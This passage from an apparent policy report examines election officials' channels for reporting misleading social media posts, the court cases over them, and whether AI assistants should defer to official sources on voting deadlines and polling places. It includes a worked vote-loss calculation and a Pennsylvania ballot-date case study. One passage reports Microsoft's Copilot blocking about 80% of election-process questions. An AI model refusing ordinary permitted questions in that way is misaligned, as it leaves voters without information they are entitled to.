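Still, official lookup tools probably help some voters, especially after changes like Los Angeles County's in 2003, when some people had trouble finding their new polling place. Nobody seems to have measured the benefit.

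### Reporting other people's posts

Any Twitter user could report a misleading election post, but the company couldn't review everything on its site. It therefore gave selected government agencies and civil society groups a faster way to report posts, the Partner Support Portal. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, noted in *O'Handley v. Weber* (2023) that election officials in at least 38 states had access. Twitter's moderators reviewed the posts these officials flagged and decided whether to act.

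California had an office for this work, the Office of Elections Cybersecurity. After the 2020 election, it announced that it had flagged nearly 300 posts to Facebook and Twitter and that the companies had promptly removed 98% of them.

Some of the office's reports had little to do with how to vote. On November 12, 2020, the commentator Rogan O'Handley called for an audit of every California ballot and wrote that election fraud was "rampant nationwide". He posted this nine days after the election, so it could not have sent anyone to the wrong polling place. According to O'Handley's complaint, the office told Twitter that the post ignored the state's existing audits and created distrust. Twitter labelled the claim as disputed and, after further posts, suspended his account the following February.

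Officials could also report through a go-between. The nonprofit Center for Internet Security runs a network for election offices, the Election Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center (EI-ISAC). All 50 states had joined by late 2018, according to Votebeat (2026), a news site about election administration. The nonprofit's *Election Security Spotlight* invited officials to send in posts with errors on topics such as election dates, mail ballot rules and polling hours. The nonprofit would raise them with the platforms and pass on any meaningful news of the outcome.

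The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also forwarded reports, a practice it called switchboarding. Brian Scully, who led the team, described the procedure in a deposition reproduced in the Louisiana Department of Justice's *Supplemental Appendix to Respondents’ Response to Petitioners’ Third Supplemental Memorandum* (2023). An election official would send CISA a post that seemed to be disinformation about their jurisdiction, and CISA would share it with the social media company, which would decide what to do under its own policies.

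*National Security Officials Worked to Flag Election ‘Misinformation’ for Social Media Companies* (Ozimek, 2023), an Epoch Times article critical of the practice, quotes the deposition in which Scully estimated that the team forwarded about 200 emails during the 2020 election. That isn't many for a national election, but the staff worked in shifts, and Scully called the work "very resource intensive".

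### The Election Integrity Partnership

The most detailed record of what platforms did with reports comes from the Election Integrity Partnership, a group of four research organisations led by teams at Stanford and the University of Washington. *The Long Fuse* (2021), the partnership's report, explains how it worked. Analysts, many of them students, opened a "ticket" for each false or misleading claim and looked for an outside fact-check. Senior analysts traced where the claim came from and how far it had spread. A manager could then tag a platform, whose staff had access to the same software. Reports that officials sent to the EI-ISAC also went into this system.

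Between September 3 and November 19, 2020, the partnership processed 639 tickets. Of these, 72% concerned claims that cast doubt on the results, and 21% concerned voting procedure. The Center for Internet Security supplied 101 tickets, most of which began with election officials. These were more likely than the rest to be about how to vote, and they included half of the tickets about fake official accounts. One of the center's tickets concerned an email to Arizona voters that impersonated the U.S. Election Assistance Commission. The email linked to a copy of a state voting website that asked for Social Security and driver's license numbers.

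The four largest participating companies replied to between 76% and 90% of the tickets that tagged them. A reply meant only that the company was looking into the matter. To see what happened to the reported posts, the partnership used software to visit 4,832 links on December 7. It found that 21% of the posts had labels, 1% were covered by warnings, 13% were gone, and 65% showed no visible change.

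The software behind these figures couldn't detect whether the company or the author had removed a post, or whether a company had shown a post to fewer people. The check also took place a month after the election, so it can't show whether a post giving a false polling place disappeared before anyone relied on it. Posts about voting procedure were the most likely to be gone, but half of the procedural tickets involved claims with fewer than 1,000 likes, shares and other reactions, and some of those might never have spread far anyway.

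California's 98% and the partnership's 35% aren't comparable, because the state's figure covers posts that its own staff had selected, while many of the partnership's links contained disputed claims about the vote count. California's figure may be high because the state reported only clear violations, or because the companies tended to go along with a government office. The percentage alone doesn't show which. None of these records show whether voters ended up better informed. The partnership complained that the platforms shared too little data for outsiders to study whether their measures worked.

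### Information or pressure?

Critics object that, through these reports, officials got private companies to do what the government may not do itself. The First Amendment protects many false statements, so an election office generally can't order someone to delete a mistaken post about fraud. If the office asks a platform to delete the post instead, the platform may feel pressure to agree, since the government can investigate or regulate it. The Senate Commerce Committee made this argument in a report accusing CISA of facilitating "censorship through 'switchboarding'" and of ignoring the distinction between foreign and domestic speech.

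Scully's deposition gives the critics some support. It includes an October 2020 report that Scully forwarded, whose sender hoped the platforms could "do more to take down the misinformation", which goes beyond making companies aware of a post. RealClearInvestigations (2023) also examined nearly 400 of the partnership's tickets and alleged that they focused mainly on the political right.

Defenders reply that the platforms applied their own rules and often did nothing. CISA's messages typically stated that it would neither reward nor punish a company for its decision. In Lawfare, researchers from the partnership write that platforms took no visible action on 65% of the links, and that most of the false narratives came from the sitting president and his inner circle. That could explain a political imbalance in the tickets even if the analysts were unbiased. Ruling out bias would require comparing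 the reported posts with similar ones that analysts saw but did not report.

The researchers' defence is weaker where it claims that removals were "concentrated" in clear violations such as phishing and fake official accounts. The original report found that posts of these types were the most likely to be removed, not that they made up most removals. Only nine of the 639 tickets were about phishing, while more than 600 links were gone by December, so most of what disappeared was probably something else.

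The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, sided with the officials in O'Handley's case. It reasoned that Twitter had enforced its own policy and was free to ignore the request, and that the 98% removal rate showed only that the state and the companies had similar aims. EFF, a civil liberties group, had argued that holding Twitter liable would probably violate the company's right to choose what it publishes. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in July 2024, according to SCOTUSblog's *O'Handley v. Weber*, which left the ruling in force without endorsing it. That October the Ninth Circuit (2024) applied the same reasoning after YouTube removed a video that California had reported.

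### What Murthy v. Missouri decided

A broader case began in 2022, when Missouri, Louisiana and several social media users sued federal officials over moderation of posts about Covid-19 and elections. A trial judge ordered a long list of agencies to stop urging platforms to remove protected speech. The Fifth Circuit, another appeals court, narrowed the order but kept much of it. It held that CISA had "significantly encouraged" the platforms' moderation decisions, though without coercing them, and that this was enough to make the government responsible for those decisions.

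The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). The majority decided only that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring this claim in court. They had to show a substantial risk that a particular official would soon cause a particular platform to restrict their speech in order to get an order about future conduct. Jim Hoft, the plaintiff with an election-related complaint, had offered no evidence that CISA or the FBI was behind the restrictions on his posts.

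The Court found that platforms had moderated similar posts before officials contacted them and had often used their own judgment afterwards. It also said that several of the trial judge's factual findings appeared to be wrong. But it accepted that officials had played a role in at least some moderation decisions. It expressly declined to say when a government request becomes unlawful pressure, so the ruling left open whether switchboarding was lawful.

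The case ended in a settlement, which the parties signed in March 2026 and the judge approved that month, according to Particle News. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree* bars CISA and two health agencies from threatening social media companies with punishment to make them suppress protected speech, and from directing the companies' moderation decisions. It lasts ten years but covers only the plaintiffs' own posts on Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube.

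The decree in *Missouri v. Biden* states that the agreement is not an admission about the facts. It does quote President Trump's claim that the federal government censored protected speech, and *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026), from Senator Schmitt's office, announced that the settlement "Concludes Federal Government Censored Americans' Protected Speech". The decree expressly lets agencies give companies information that the companies "are free to use as they wish". Simply forwarding a county clerk's report seems to fit that description, so the decree is not the main obstacle to a federal reporting channel.

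### The federal withdrawal

CISA had already closed the channel by then. Scully testified that the agency's director ended switchboarding in April 2022. The Supreme Court put the end in mid-2022, and the agency told CyberScoop that it hadn't offered the service for that year's election. CyberScoop reported that by 2024 CISA's work on disinformation consisted mostly of promoting state and local officials as the authoritative sources on voting.

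The second Trump administration then withdrew much of the remaining support. On March 3, 2025, CISA told state officials in an email obtained by Votebeat (2025) that it had halted its election security work and ended funding for the EI-ISAC. Most of the lost support was unrelated to social media posts. The Brennan Center (2026) testified that in 2023 and 2024 CISA had carried out more than 700 cybersecurity assessments and 1,300 physical security assessments for local election jurisdictions. In November 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Elections Face Security Test as DHS Cuts Local Support* (2025), the agency also dropped the Election Day situation room it had used to share news of threats.

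States have replaced only part of this. In the Brennan Center's *Survey Finds Election Officials Remain Concerned About Safety, Lack of Government Support* (2026), 75% of 834 local officials said their state or local government had provided no extra resources to make up for the cuts. The EI-ISAC survives as part of a wider network for state and local governments, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center*. But NOTUS's *States Are Struggling to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled* reports that the network has lost staff and that Georgia, Minnesota, Washington and New Mexico had to pay this year for a service the federal government used to fund.

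Election officials still had some contact with CISA. According to NPR's *Voting officials fear DHS may actually be a threat to elections this year* (2026), CISA said it still offered free services on request, but an official described "radio silence" when election offices got in touch. In August, after losing about a third of its workforce, CISA held a security call with state officials, according to PBS News. A letter that Senator Padilla's office published in September (2026) asked the agency why it had not followed Congress's direction to restore the EI-ISAC's funding.

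Money alone may not repair election officials' relationship with the federal government. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center told Hendrix that many officials would now refuse federal help because they no longer trust the government and the people they used to work with are gone. That trust had taken years to build. One elected official who was initially wary of CISA told Votebeat that the agency's leaders had won him over by setting clear limits on what it would do. An AI provider wanting to set up a reporting channel for wrong answers today would do better to go to the states directly.

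### Why supplying facts lasted longer

The effort to supply platforms with voting information has lasted longer than the federal effort to report posts to them. The Voting Information Project has operated through five presidential elections and continued after its main funder left, and its operator now also supplies data for AI assistants. CISA's switchboarding, in which the agency forwarded election officials' reports of posts to platforms, ended within two years of its busiest election.

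This doesn't prove that supplying facts worked better. Reporting ended amid lawsuits and political conflict, not because a study had found it useless, and it may well have removed some phishing pages that would have been used to steal voters' personal data. Supplying official facts did have practical advantages. Publishing polling locations doesn't require anyone to delete a post, and it reduces phone calls to the county. It also never depended on a federal agency, so a new president could not end it.

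Not every project of this kind lasted in the same form. Companies built many of their voting pages for one election, and the Voting Information Project spent more than a year looking for a new home. It survived in large part because Google remained interested and Democracy Works was willing to take it on.

### When the company's own product is wrong

The old reporting channels dealt with posts written by users, whereas an assistant's mistakes come from the provider's own product. Suppose a clerk in Arizona reports a tweet that gives the state's old deadline for fixing a mismatched signature. Removing it would take down a citizen's post, but a provider could correct the same mistake in its assistant's answer without silencing any user.

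The censorship objection is therefore much weaker when officials report a wrong date or address in an assistant's answer. Still, a provider may have speech rights of its own, and a state could use the same channel to ask for more favorable answers about its audits or its record on fraud. O'Handley's post was about that sort of question. Officials could avoid the second problem by reporting only procedural errors and citing the statute or official page that settles each one. They could also publish their reports. Much of the argument over 2020 has relied on emails and tickets released through lawsuits and congressional requests, which made ordinary messages look secretive.

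Providers should also expect to act on far more than 35% of valid reports. A platform had to decide whether a post broke its rules, and it could reasonably leave up a misleading opinion that didn't. A provider only has to check whether its answer matches the election rule, and it has no good reason to leave a wrong answer uncorrected.

A shared intake point for these reports would still be useful. In 2020 an official could send one report to the EI-ISAC and go back to running the election. The five secretaries of state who complained about Grok in 2024 had to write to the company's owner. A report about an assistant can also accomplish more than one about a social media post, because a provider that fixes the cause of a wrong answer can correct it for everyone who asks later. The partnership had to list separate links for copies of the same false claim. But the intake point would need staff.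 CISA's team found 200 emails a burden, and reports about assistants take longer to check because the answers vary.

Officials will still need a way to report web pages published by third parties. An assistant that searches the web could find a fake election site like the one in Arizona and give voters the link. The provider can stop citing the site, but it will stay online until the hosting company or the police deal with it.

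## Should an assistant defer to official sources on voting logistics?

An assistant should defer to official sources on deadlines, polling places and similar facts. When the responsible election office's current information differs from a news story or from what the model learned in training, the assistant should give the voter the office's version. It should still answer the question. Much of the argument over deference comes from confusing deference with other demands, some of which would leave voters worse off.

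### Four different demands

Suppose an Ohio voter asks when a mailed ballot is due. One demand is that the assistant link to the official source, the secretary of state's website. Another is that it read that website and take the date from it.

An assistant that defers to official sources gives the official date even if it has also found an article about Mississippi's grace period or learned Ohio's old ten-day rule in training. Under the strictest form of deference, it says nothing beyond the official source, and either repeats the official text or sends the voter to the website without answering.

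An assistant can meet one of these demands and fail the others. A link doesn't show that the answer came from the linked page. States United cites a study commissioned by The New York Times in which Google's AI Overviews made claims that their cited sources didn't support, at rates between 37% and 56% depending on the model. That study used general questions, not election questions. In 2024 ChatGPT was supposed to send voters to CanIVote.org, but Route Fifty's *To build trust in elections, focus on the ground level* (2024) reports that a CBS News investigation that June found it giving wrong voting information for some battleground states.

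An assistant that gives only the official deadline can leave out useful advice, such as a warning on the eve of Ohio's primary that the mail would probably be too slow.

Advocates ask for different combinations of these. States United wants every answer to link to the state's election website and platforms to rank state and local government sources above Wikipedia and national news. Democracy Works wants live data, links and no paraphrasing of its records, but it also wants the assistant to add context. *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*, a 2024 study by AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated systems, comes closest to the strictest demand. It recommends that models guide people to reliable human-written information instead of trying to summarise it.

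### Why the election office's version should win

An assistant should defer to official sources on voting logistics mainly because the election office acts on its own understanding of the rules. If an Ohio county board treats 7:30 p.m. on Election Day as the deadline, it will reject an ordinary mailed ballot that arrives at 8:00, whatever an assistant told the voter. Even a board that has misread the law will apply its misreading until a court or the state corrects it. The case for deferring is simpler for polling places, because the local office usually chooses them and other sources can only report its choice.

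Election offices also learn of changes early. If a judge orders a polling place to stay open an extra hour, officials have to tell the poll workers, so the office knows before most reporters do. A busy county may take a while to update its website, and an assistant can only defer to what the office has published. But other sources usually have to wait for the office too.

States United argues that only election offices are legally responsible for getting their own area's rules right. Voters can complain to a named official, and in many places they can vote that official out. In States United's main study, 12.3% of the links in AI answers went to Wikipedia, many of them in answers about candidates. Wikipedia's volunteers have no duty to correct a wrong date, though they may do so quickly.

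Deference also keeps providers out of legal disputes. While the Mississippi case was before the courts, a model could have found good arguments on both sides about whether ballots may arrive after Election Day, but voters needed to know whether their county would count those ballots. Officials sometimes publish wrong or conflicting dates, and an assistant needs a way to handle them, but a model that relied on its own reading of the law instead of official guidance would produce many more.

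### What election officials want

Many officials want voters to go directly to election authorities instead of asking an assistant. Minnesota's secretary of state, Steve Simon, told ABC News that "the most trusted source are people who administer elections". The National Association of Secretaries of State (NASS) runs the #TrustedInfo2026 campaign to direct voters to election officials' websites and social media pages. *New York warns voters to verify AI-generated election claims before sharing* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Letitia James, warned three weeks before the midterms that chatbots can get polling places, deadlines and voting requirements wrong.

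West Virginia's secretary of state is slightly less strict. In *When It Comes to Secure And Fair Elections, Trust Matters*, Warner (2026) advises voters to use an AI answer as a starting point but never as the final authority, and to check it with the secretary's office or the county clerk.

Checking with an official source is good advice for an individual voter, since a phone call is little trouble compared with a lost vote, but it is less useful as a plan for a product that millions of people use. AlgorithmWatch points out that general reminders to check information do little when people have come to a chatbot for an easy answer. A provider that knows most users won't check should try to get the answer right.

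New Hampshire official David Scanlan told ABC News that voters should rely only on officials for accurate information, but added that AI might eventually help officials get information out quickly.

In July 2026, the Arizona secretary of state's office updated BallotBot, a virtual assistant on its website. BallotBot covers registration, early voting, ballot tracking, voting locations and identification, and is available at any hour in English and Spanish, according to MeriTalk SLG's *Arizona Launches Updated AI Ballot Assistant for 2026 Election Cycle*.

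BallotBot users tap prepared options and can't type their own questions, according to StateScoop's *Arizona secretary of state expands AI chatbot ahead of midterm elections*. Tapping "Something else" brings up a phone number and an email address. StateScoop notes that such a limited tool doesn't need AI, and the secretary of state's office didn't reply when asked why it used AI.

The design makes sense for an office that is accountable for its answers, because it removes the risk that software will misunderstand the question. But the voter must work out which button applies. Someone who has moved between counties, or who is travelling when the county questions their signature, may not know the name of the procedure they need. A general assistant can identify the procedure from the voter's own description, then use the office's facts to answer.

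### Objections to deference

One objection is that official information can be hard to find and understand. Democracy Works notes that finding the right website among so many election jurisdictions can be slow and frustrating, and a voter may not know whether the city, the county or the state handles a particular question. States United, which recommends state websites, admits that they vary in quality. Even the right page may not help much. Democracy Works warns that a chatbot that quotes state law word for word without explaining it makes it harder for voters to know what to do.

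This is a strong argument against giving voters bare links or repeating official text without explanation. It isn't an argument against deference, because an assistant can do the searching and explaining and still rely on the official page for the date. If the page doesn't make the date clear, the assistant should say so and give the voter the election office's phone number.

A second problem is that few people follow links. Democracy Works describes every extra click as a point where voters may drop off, and Lieb's analysis of browsing data supports that worry. OpenAI (2024) reported that roughly a million ChatGPT responses directed people to CanIVote.org in the month before that year's election, but that figure doesn't show how many people visited the site.

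The best response puts the official date or address in the answer itself, so the voter sees it without clicking. Voters still need links when they have to do something on an official website. Linzer, an expert interviewed by CyberScoop, said the best thing companies can do is connect chats directly to the most important sources, such as the page where people can register.

Providers that only refer people elsewhere may also leave them with no information. AlgorithmWatch collected nearly 600,000 responses from four models around three German state elections in 2024. By the end, Microsoft's Copilot was blocking about 80% of questions about the election process. Only about 5–10% of the answers it did give, across all election topics, had clear factual errors.

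The blocked questions were a different mix, so Copilot might have done better or worse on them. If its error rate had been similar, Microsoft would have turned away 10 to 20 people for each one it saved from a clear mistake. AlgorithmWatch still counted the extra blocking as an improvement. It had reason to be cautious, since the Gemini model it tested through a developer interface got 45% to 60% of its answers wrong. Models have improved since then, so a recommendation based on such poor ones needs to be reconsidered.

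The case for deference is hardest to reconcile with the June 2026 test by de la Fuente and colleagues, in which the two most accurate models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, relied on government sites to very different degrees.

But a citation count doesn't show which source determined the answer. Gemini often cited civic groups and commercial sites such as Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, and these sites can copy a state's deadline correctly. The test also graded answers mainly against official sources, so a model's answers had to match them to score well, whatever it cited. The result is a good reason not to require a certain share of government links, but it doesn't suggest that a model's answer should override the county's when the two differ.

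### Answer or refer? A calculation for 1,000 voters

Whether an assistant should answer questions about voting logistics or only refer people to official sources depends on how often its answers are wrong, how many people follow a referral, and how much harm a wrong answer or an unfollowed referral does. A simple calculation can combine these factors.

Suppose 1,000 people ask about a voting rule they don't know. If the assistant answers directly, a share *e* of them get a wrong answer. If it only refers them to the official website, a share *c* follow the link and, for simplicity, all of them find the right answer there. The rest remain uninformed. Let *m* be the chance that a misinformed person loses their vote, and *u* the chance that an uninformed person does. Direct answers then cost fewer votes when

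*e* × *m* < (1 − *c*) × *u*

The June test suggests a value of 12% for *e*, the share of English answers that were outdated or inaccurate. The other starting values are assumptions, because nobody seems to have measured them for voting questions: 10% of people follow the link, a misinformed person has a 20% chance of losing their vote, and an uninformed person has a 5% chance. Being misinformed should usually be worse, since uninformed people know they still need an answer and may ask someone else.

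With these numbers, direct answers mislead 120 people and result in 24 lost votes, while referral leaves 900 people uninformed and results in 45 lost votes. The table keeps the assumed loss rates of 20% and 5% fixed and varies the other numbers.

| Situation | Wrong answers (*e*) | Follow the link (*c*, assumed) | Votes lost with direct answers | Votes lost with referral only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
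| June 2026 error rate | 12% | 10% | 24 | 45 |
| Same, but most people follow the link | 12% | 60% | 24 | 20 |
| Early 2024 error rate | 51% | 10% | 102 | 45 |
| Accurate data feed (error rate assumed) | 3% | 60% | 6 | 20 |

The early 2024 row uses the error rate that Angwin and colleagues found, although some of their questions weren't about procedure. At that rate, referring voters works much better than answering them, so Google and OpenAI had good reason to send voters elsewhere that year. By 2026 the case for answering had probably grown stronger.

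The harm a wrong answer causes matters as much as how often it occurs. In the first row, referral is the better choice only if a wrong answer is more than 7.5 times as likely as no answer to cost someone their vote (0.9 divided by 0.12). If half of the people followed the link, the threshold would be about four times. A wrong registration deadline could easily be that harmful in a state without same-day registration, because a voter who misses the real deadline can't register in time to vote. A wrong polling place is often less serious, since poll workers can redirect someone who arrives early enough.

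Incomplete answers could also change the result. Another 16% of the English answers in June left out something important, and the calculation so far assumes that these did no harm. If each of the 160 people given incomplete answers had a 13% chance of losing their vote, direct answers would lead to about 45 lost votes, the same as referral. However, the calculation also underestimates the votes lost through referral, because it assumes that everyone who opens the official page finds and understands the right rule.

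The last row gives the best argument for deference. A provider has little control over how many people click a link, but it can lower its error rate by deferring to reliable official data. If that cut errors to 3%, referral would do better only when more than 88% of people followed the link.

Including a link with a direct answer helps much less. If 1% of the 120 misinformed people opened it and noticed the mistake, about one of them would avoid acting on the wrong answer. The link is still worth including because it takes the provider almost no effort.

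Providers can combine direct answers with referrals. Democracy Works describes hybrid products that answer with dates and deadlines from its data, then send people to a trusted page for the next step. An assistant could also answer questions about statewide deadlines directly but refer questions about village elections to the clerk.

### Where deference should stop

Deference works best for deadlines and locations because each has one right answer on a given day, and a public office sets or applies it. Rules on identification and on who may return a ballot are similar. De la Fuente and colleagues found that models sometimes wrongly suggested that anyone could return another person's ballot. Some states restrict this, and a violation can be a crime. An assistant should follow the state's rule even when a popular article contradicts it.

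The source also has to be the office responsible for the matter. PBS News Hour's *State officials on Trump's efforts to reshape elections* (2026) shows election officials from Arizona and Georgia responding in July to a speech by President Trump about changing how people vote. Although the president is an official, his speech doesn't change Arizona's ballot deadline, so an assistant should keep giving the state's rule unless a law or court order changes it.

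The case for deferring is weaker when a voter wants help choosing between options, such as voting by mail or at an early voting site. The election office can supply the dates and conditions for both, but it doesn't know that the voter works nights or can't drive. It may also prefer the method that is easier for it to run. An assistant should take the rules from the office, then do its own reasoning about the voter's situation and make clear which part is the rule and which is its suggestion.

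Models are more likely to go wrong when a source doesn't directly cover the question than when they only have to repeat a date. There is some related evidence from party politics. *Polistemics* (Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues, 2026) gave three models short passages about parties' positions in the 2025 German and Dutch elections, then scored whether their answers represented the passage accurately, stayed neutral and expressed the right amount of confidence.

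The average score for Germany was 97% when the passages were clear. It barely changed when the researchers swapped in an opposing party's position, which contradicted what the models had probably learned in training. The score fell to 86% when the relevant passage was missing, 85% when the passage was vague and 80% when two passages conflicted.

The numbers are for party positions, so they don't carry over to voting rules. But the pattern suggests that models can follow a clear source even when it conflicts with their memory, and are less dependable when they have to fill a gap in it. So when a rule has several conditions, an assistant may do better to give the answer for each case than to give one confident instruction.

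Explanation may still be worth the risk. *A nonpartisan source grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Those who used a chatbot based on nonpartisan sources rated its information as trustworthy and reported stronger intentions to vote. People don't always act on their intentions, though, and a voter guide covers more than procedure.

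A trial designed at the University of Maryland addresses the question more directly. The researchers planned to randomly assign residents of Montgomery County, Maryland, to one of three groups during the November 2026 election. One group would ask a chatbot about voting, registration and election procedures, and a control group would answer questions unrelated to elections.

An assistant should not defer to an election office on how well the office has done its job. If a voter asks why the lines were so long in one county or whether officials broke the law, the office's explanation is evidence, but the office also has an interest in the answer. The assistant should also consider court rulings, outside audits and good reporting, and sometimes give them more weight. California flagged a post that attacked the state's own audits, which shows how easily an office can end up defending itself when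 it is supposed to be correcting false information.

The same applies to claims about fraud and election security. Officials often know the most about how they check signatures or test voting machines, and an assistant should use that knowledge. But it shouldn't treat a claim as settled just because an official made it, especially when federal and state officials contradict each other. In the June test, 40% of the citations in answers to false or misleading claims were to news media, while answers about procedure relied mostly on government sites. That difference seems right, because an assistant answering questions about a disputed election needs sources outside the government that ran it.

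Some questions involve both logistics and safety. A voter might ask where the nearest drop box is and whether it is safe to use. The assistant should take the location and closing time from the county. On safety, it can explain the county's precautions, but it should also look for court findings, independent reviews and reports of tampering.

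## What should an assistant do when official sources are wrong, outdated or in conflict?

When official sources disagree, an assistant should find out which authority decides the matter for this voter and whether a court has changed the rule since that authority last updated its instructions. If doubt remains, it should recommend whatever protects the vote under either version, mention the conflict and name an office to call. In Pennsylvania, courts have reversed one another so often on whether voters must handwrite a date on the ballot envelope that advice to write the date anyway has served voters better than the newest official instruction.

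### How official information fails

Often an old document stays online, like the calendar on Hamilton County's website that lists Ohio's former ballot deadline. An office can also publish a mistake. In 2012, Maricopa County, Arizona, gave some voters a document that listed the correct election date, November 6, in English but November 8 in Spanish. An assistant could catch that error because federal law sets the date. It would have more trouble with a mistyped polling place address, unless the county had published the correct one somewhere else.

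Sometimes every official page is genuine and recent, but the authorities disagree. A county may want to deviate from the state's rule, a court may overturn the state's instructions, or the president may claim a power that belongs to the states and Congress. Pennsylvania has had all of these disputes since 2022.

Other sites only look official, like the copy of a state voting website that asked Arizona voters for their Social Security numbers in 2020. Checking the web address helps, but not always. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Mail-in and Absentee Ballot* page says that the state's addresses end in "pa.gov" or "pennsylvania.gov", and that government sites "often" end in .gov. But *Vote By Mail*, which appears to be Union County's instructions, is on Google Sites, where anyone can build a page.

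An assistant that trusted only .gov addresses would reject that page. It would do better to start from the state's list of county election offices and confirm the page with the county. Checking the address also wouldn't have revealed that Hamilton County's calendar was old, because a genuine address shows only who published a page.

An election office might also mislead voters on purpose. This is hard to document, because a false date looks the same whether somebody lied or made a typing error. The motive makes little difference to the voter's immediate question, since the assistant has to find the real rule elsewhere either way. It matters more when the assistant is deciding whether to trust what the office publishes next.

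### Pennsylvania's handwritten date

Pennsylvanians who vote by mail must sign and date a declaration on the outer envelope. Some forget the date or write their date of birth instead. Voters and Democratic groups who sued over the rule say officials discarded more than 10,000 ballots over missing or incorrect dates in the 2022 general election and 4,500 in 2024, after the envelope was redesigned (Chung, 2026, *Supreme Court asks Trump administration views on Pennsylvania mail-in ballot dispute*).

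Pennsylvania's official position on mail-in ballots with a missing or wrong date changed during the 2022 election. On September 26, the state told counties to count those that arrived on time, according to Democracy Docket's *After U.S. Supreme Court Order, Pennsylvania Clarifies Mail-in Ballot Guidance*. On October 11, the U.S. Supreme Court voided a federal appeals ruling that had required counties to count them.

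Leigh Chapman, Pennsylvania's top election official, told counties that nothing had changed. But she conceded that courts could make her guidance outdated, possibly during that election, according to Spotlight PA (2022). The state's supreme court did so on November 1, a week before counting began, when it ruled that officials could not count these ballots, according to LehighValleyNews.com's *Pennsylvania court* (2022).

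Under the September guidance, leaving the date out was still a mistake, but counties had to count the ballot anyway. An assistant could easily have turned that into "you don't need to date your ballot". A voter who followed that advice in early October could have lost their vote, even though the assistant had found the newest instructions from the right office.

Much the same happened in 2024. In September, Pennsylvania's supreme court voided a two-week-old decision against enforcing the handwritten date requirement for mail ballots (Walker, 2024, *High court voids ruling on mail ballots missing handwritten dates*). On October 30, with six days of voting left, a lower court again sided with voters who had made mistakes (Butler Eagle, 2024, *Pennsylvania court loosens mail ballot rules, but a fast-track appeal is likely*). The supreme court paused that ruling two days later (Democracy Docket).

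After the election, officials in three counties still wanted to count their undated ballots, roughly 1,500 in all, but the state's supreme court told them not to in a 4–3 decision (Spotlight PA (2024)). Although the counties handled the ballots, their view of the rule did not protect voters from having undated ballots excluded.

On August 26, 2025, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, ruled that counties may not reject a ballot because of its date. According to Votebeat, the judges considered the date requirement only a minimal burden but found the state's reasons for it too weak. The Butler Eagle reported that courts had ordered counties to count such ballots in more than half a dozen cases, and that higher courts had restored the requirement every time. That history was a good reason not to treat the new ruling as final.

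The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in October 2025, and the Republican National Committee asked the U.S. Supreme Court to take it in February 2026, according to the Supreme Court's docket, *No. 25-962* (2026). In June the justices asked for the Trump administration's view. In *Trump DOJ asks Supreme Court to make voting restrictions harder to challenge*, Rivas (2026) reports that the administration replied on December 2, a month after the midterms, and urged the justices to hear the case.

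The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* asks for the return of Pennsylvania's rule and also questions whether courts should apply their usual test for election laws to any nondiscriminatory rule about casting ballots. If the justices agreed, courts would strike down fewer state rules. Official instructions would then change less often, but it would be harder for voters to challenge unfair ones.

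### What assistants told voters, and what they should have

In June 2026, ten months after the appeals ruling, de la Fuente and colleagues asked the models in English and Spanish whether a voter would hear about a mistake on a mailed ballot. Every model missed the ruling in one or both languages, wrongly stating that a missing or incorrect date alone could get the ballot rejected.

The old rule was easy to find. Pennsylvania's 2024 poster *Voting by Mail Ballot* tells voters that their ballot will count only if they sign and date the outer envelope. In early 2026, half a year after the ruling, Jefferson, a university in Philadelphia, still had a similar warning on its *Voting Information* page.

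The harm from the outdated answer depends on when the voter reads it. It does almost no harm if the voter hasn't mailed the ballot yet, because they will just write the date. But someone who has already mailed an undated envelope may conclude that their vote is lost and give up.

The appeals court changed what happens when a voter leaves off the date or gets it wrong, but the instruction to voters stayed the same. The leaflet that goes out with the ballot, the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Instructions—Make your ballot count!*, still asks voters to write the date they sign. An assistant should distinguish the instruction from the consequence of not following it. In October 2026, a good answer would have been something like: "Sign the envelope and write today's date. Under a 2025 court ruling, your county can't reject the ballot just because the date is missing or wrong, but the case is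 still before the Supreme Court, so it's safest to get it right."

A voter who had already mailed the ballot needed different advice. WHYY's *So you made a mistake on your mail ballot* (2026) explains that voters can track their ballot on a state website and that counties must notify anyone whose ballot they plan to reject. Most counties let voters fix the error. Voters who get this notice can also cast a provisional ballot at the polls on Election Day, and the state's supreme court has ruled that counties must count it. The assistant should have told this voter that the ballot would probably count and advised them to check its status and call the county if anything looked wrong.

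Even a U.S. Supreme Court decision might not end the uncertainty. In January 2025, Pennsylvania's supreme court agreed to decide whether the date requirement violates the state constitution. If it ruled for voters, counties could still have to count undated ballots even if the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the requirement. An assistant that read only the national headline would then give the wrong answer again, though advising voters to write the correct date would still be safe.

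### Two presidential orders

In the date dispute, courts overruled a state's own instructions. President Trump's orders on elections created a different problem, because a voter could find conflicting official statements from two levels of government.

Trump tried to ban grace periods for mailed ballots in federal elections with an order he signed on March 25, 2025, according to Voting Rights Lab's *Supreme Court Upholds Ballot Postmark Grace Period Laws* (2026). A federal judge blocked the ban in June 2025 (JURIST's *US Supreme Court to decide if states can count mail-in ballots* (2025)). The Brennan Center, one of the groups that successfully challenged key parts of the order, argues that Trump claimed powers the Constitution leaves to the states and Congress.

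The Supreme Court's Mississippi decision in June 2026 weakened the ban further, because the Court found that the federal statutes Trump had relied on were compatible with grace periods. An assistant that ranked sources by seniority of office would have chosen the president's deadline over Mississippi's and wrongly told voters there that their ballots had to arrive by Election Day.

Trump signed another order in March 2026, this time to restrict mail voting. A federal judge in Boston blocked it on June 25. In August the Supreme Court gave the order preliminary approval, and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, responded, "Nothing has changed here in Pennsylvania for November's election", according to The Keystone's *No changes yet to Pa.’s mail-in voting process following Supreme Court order* (2026).

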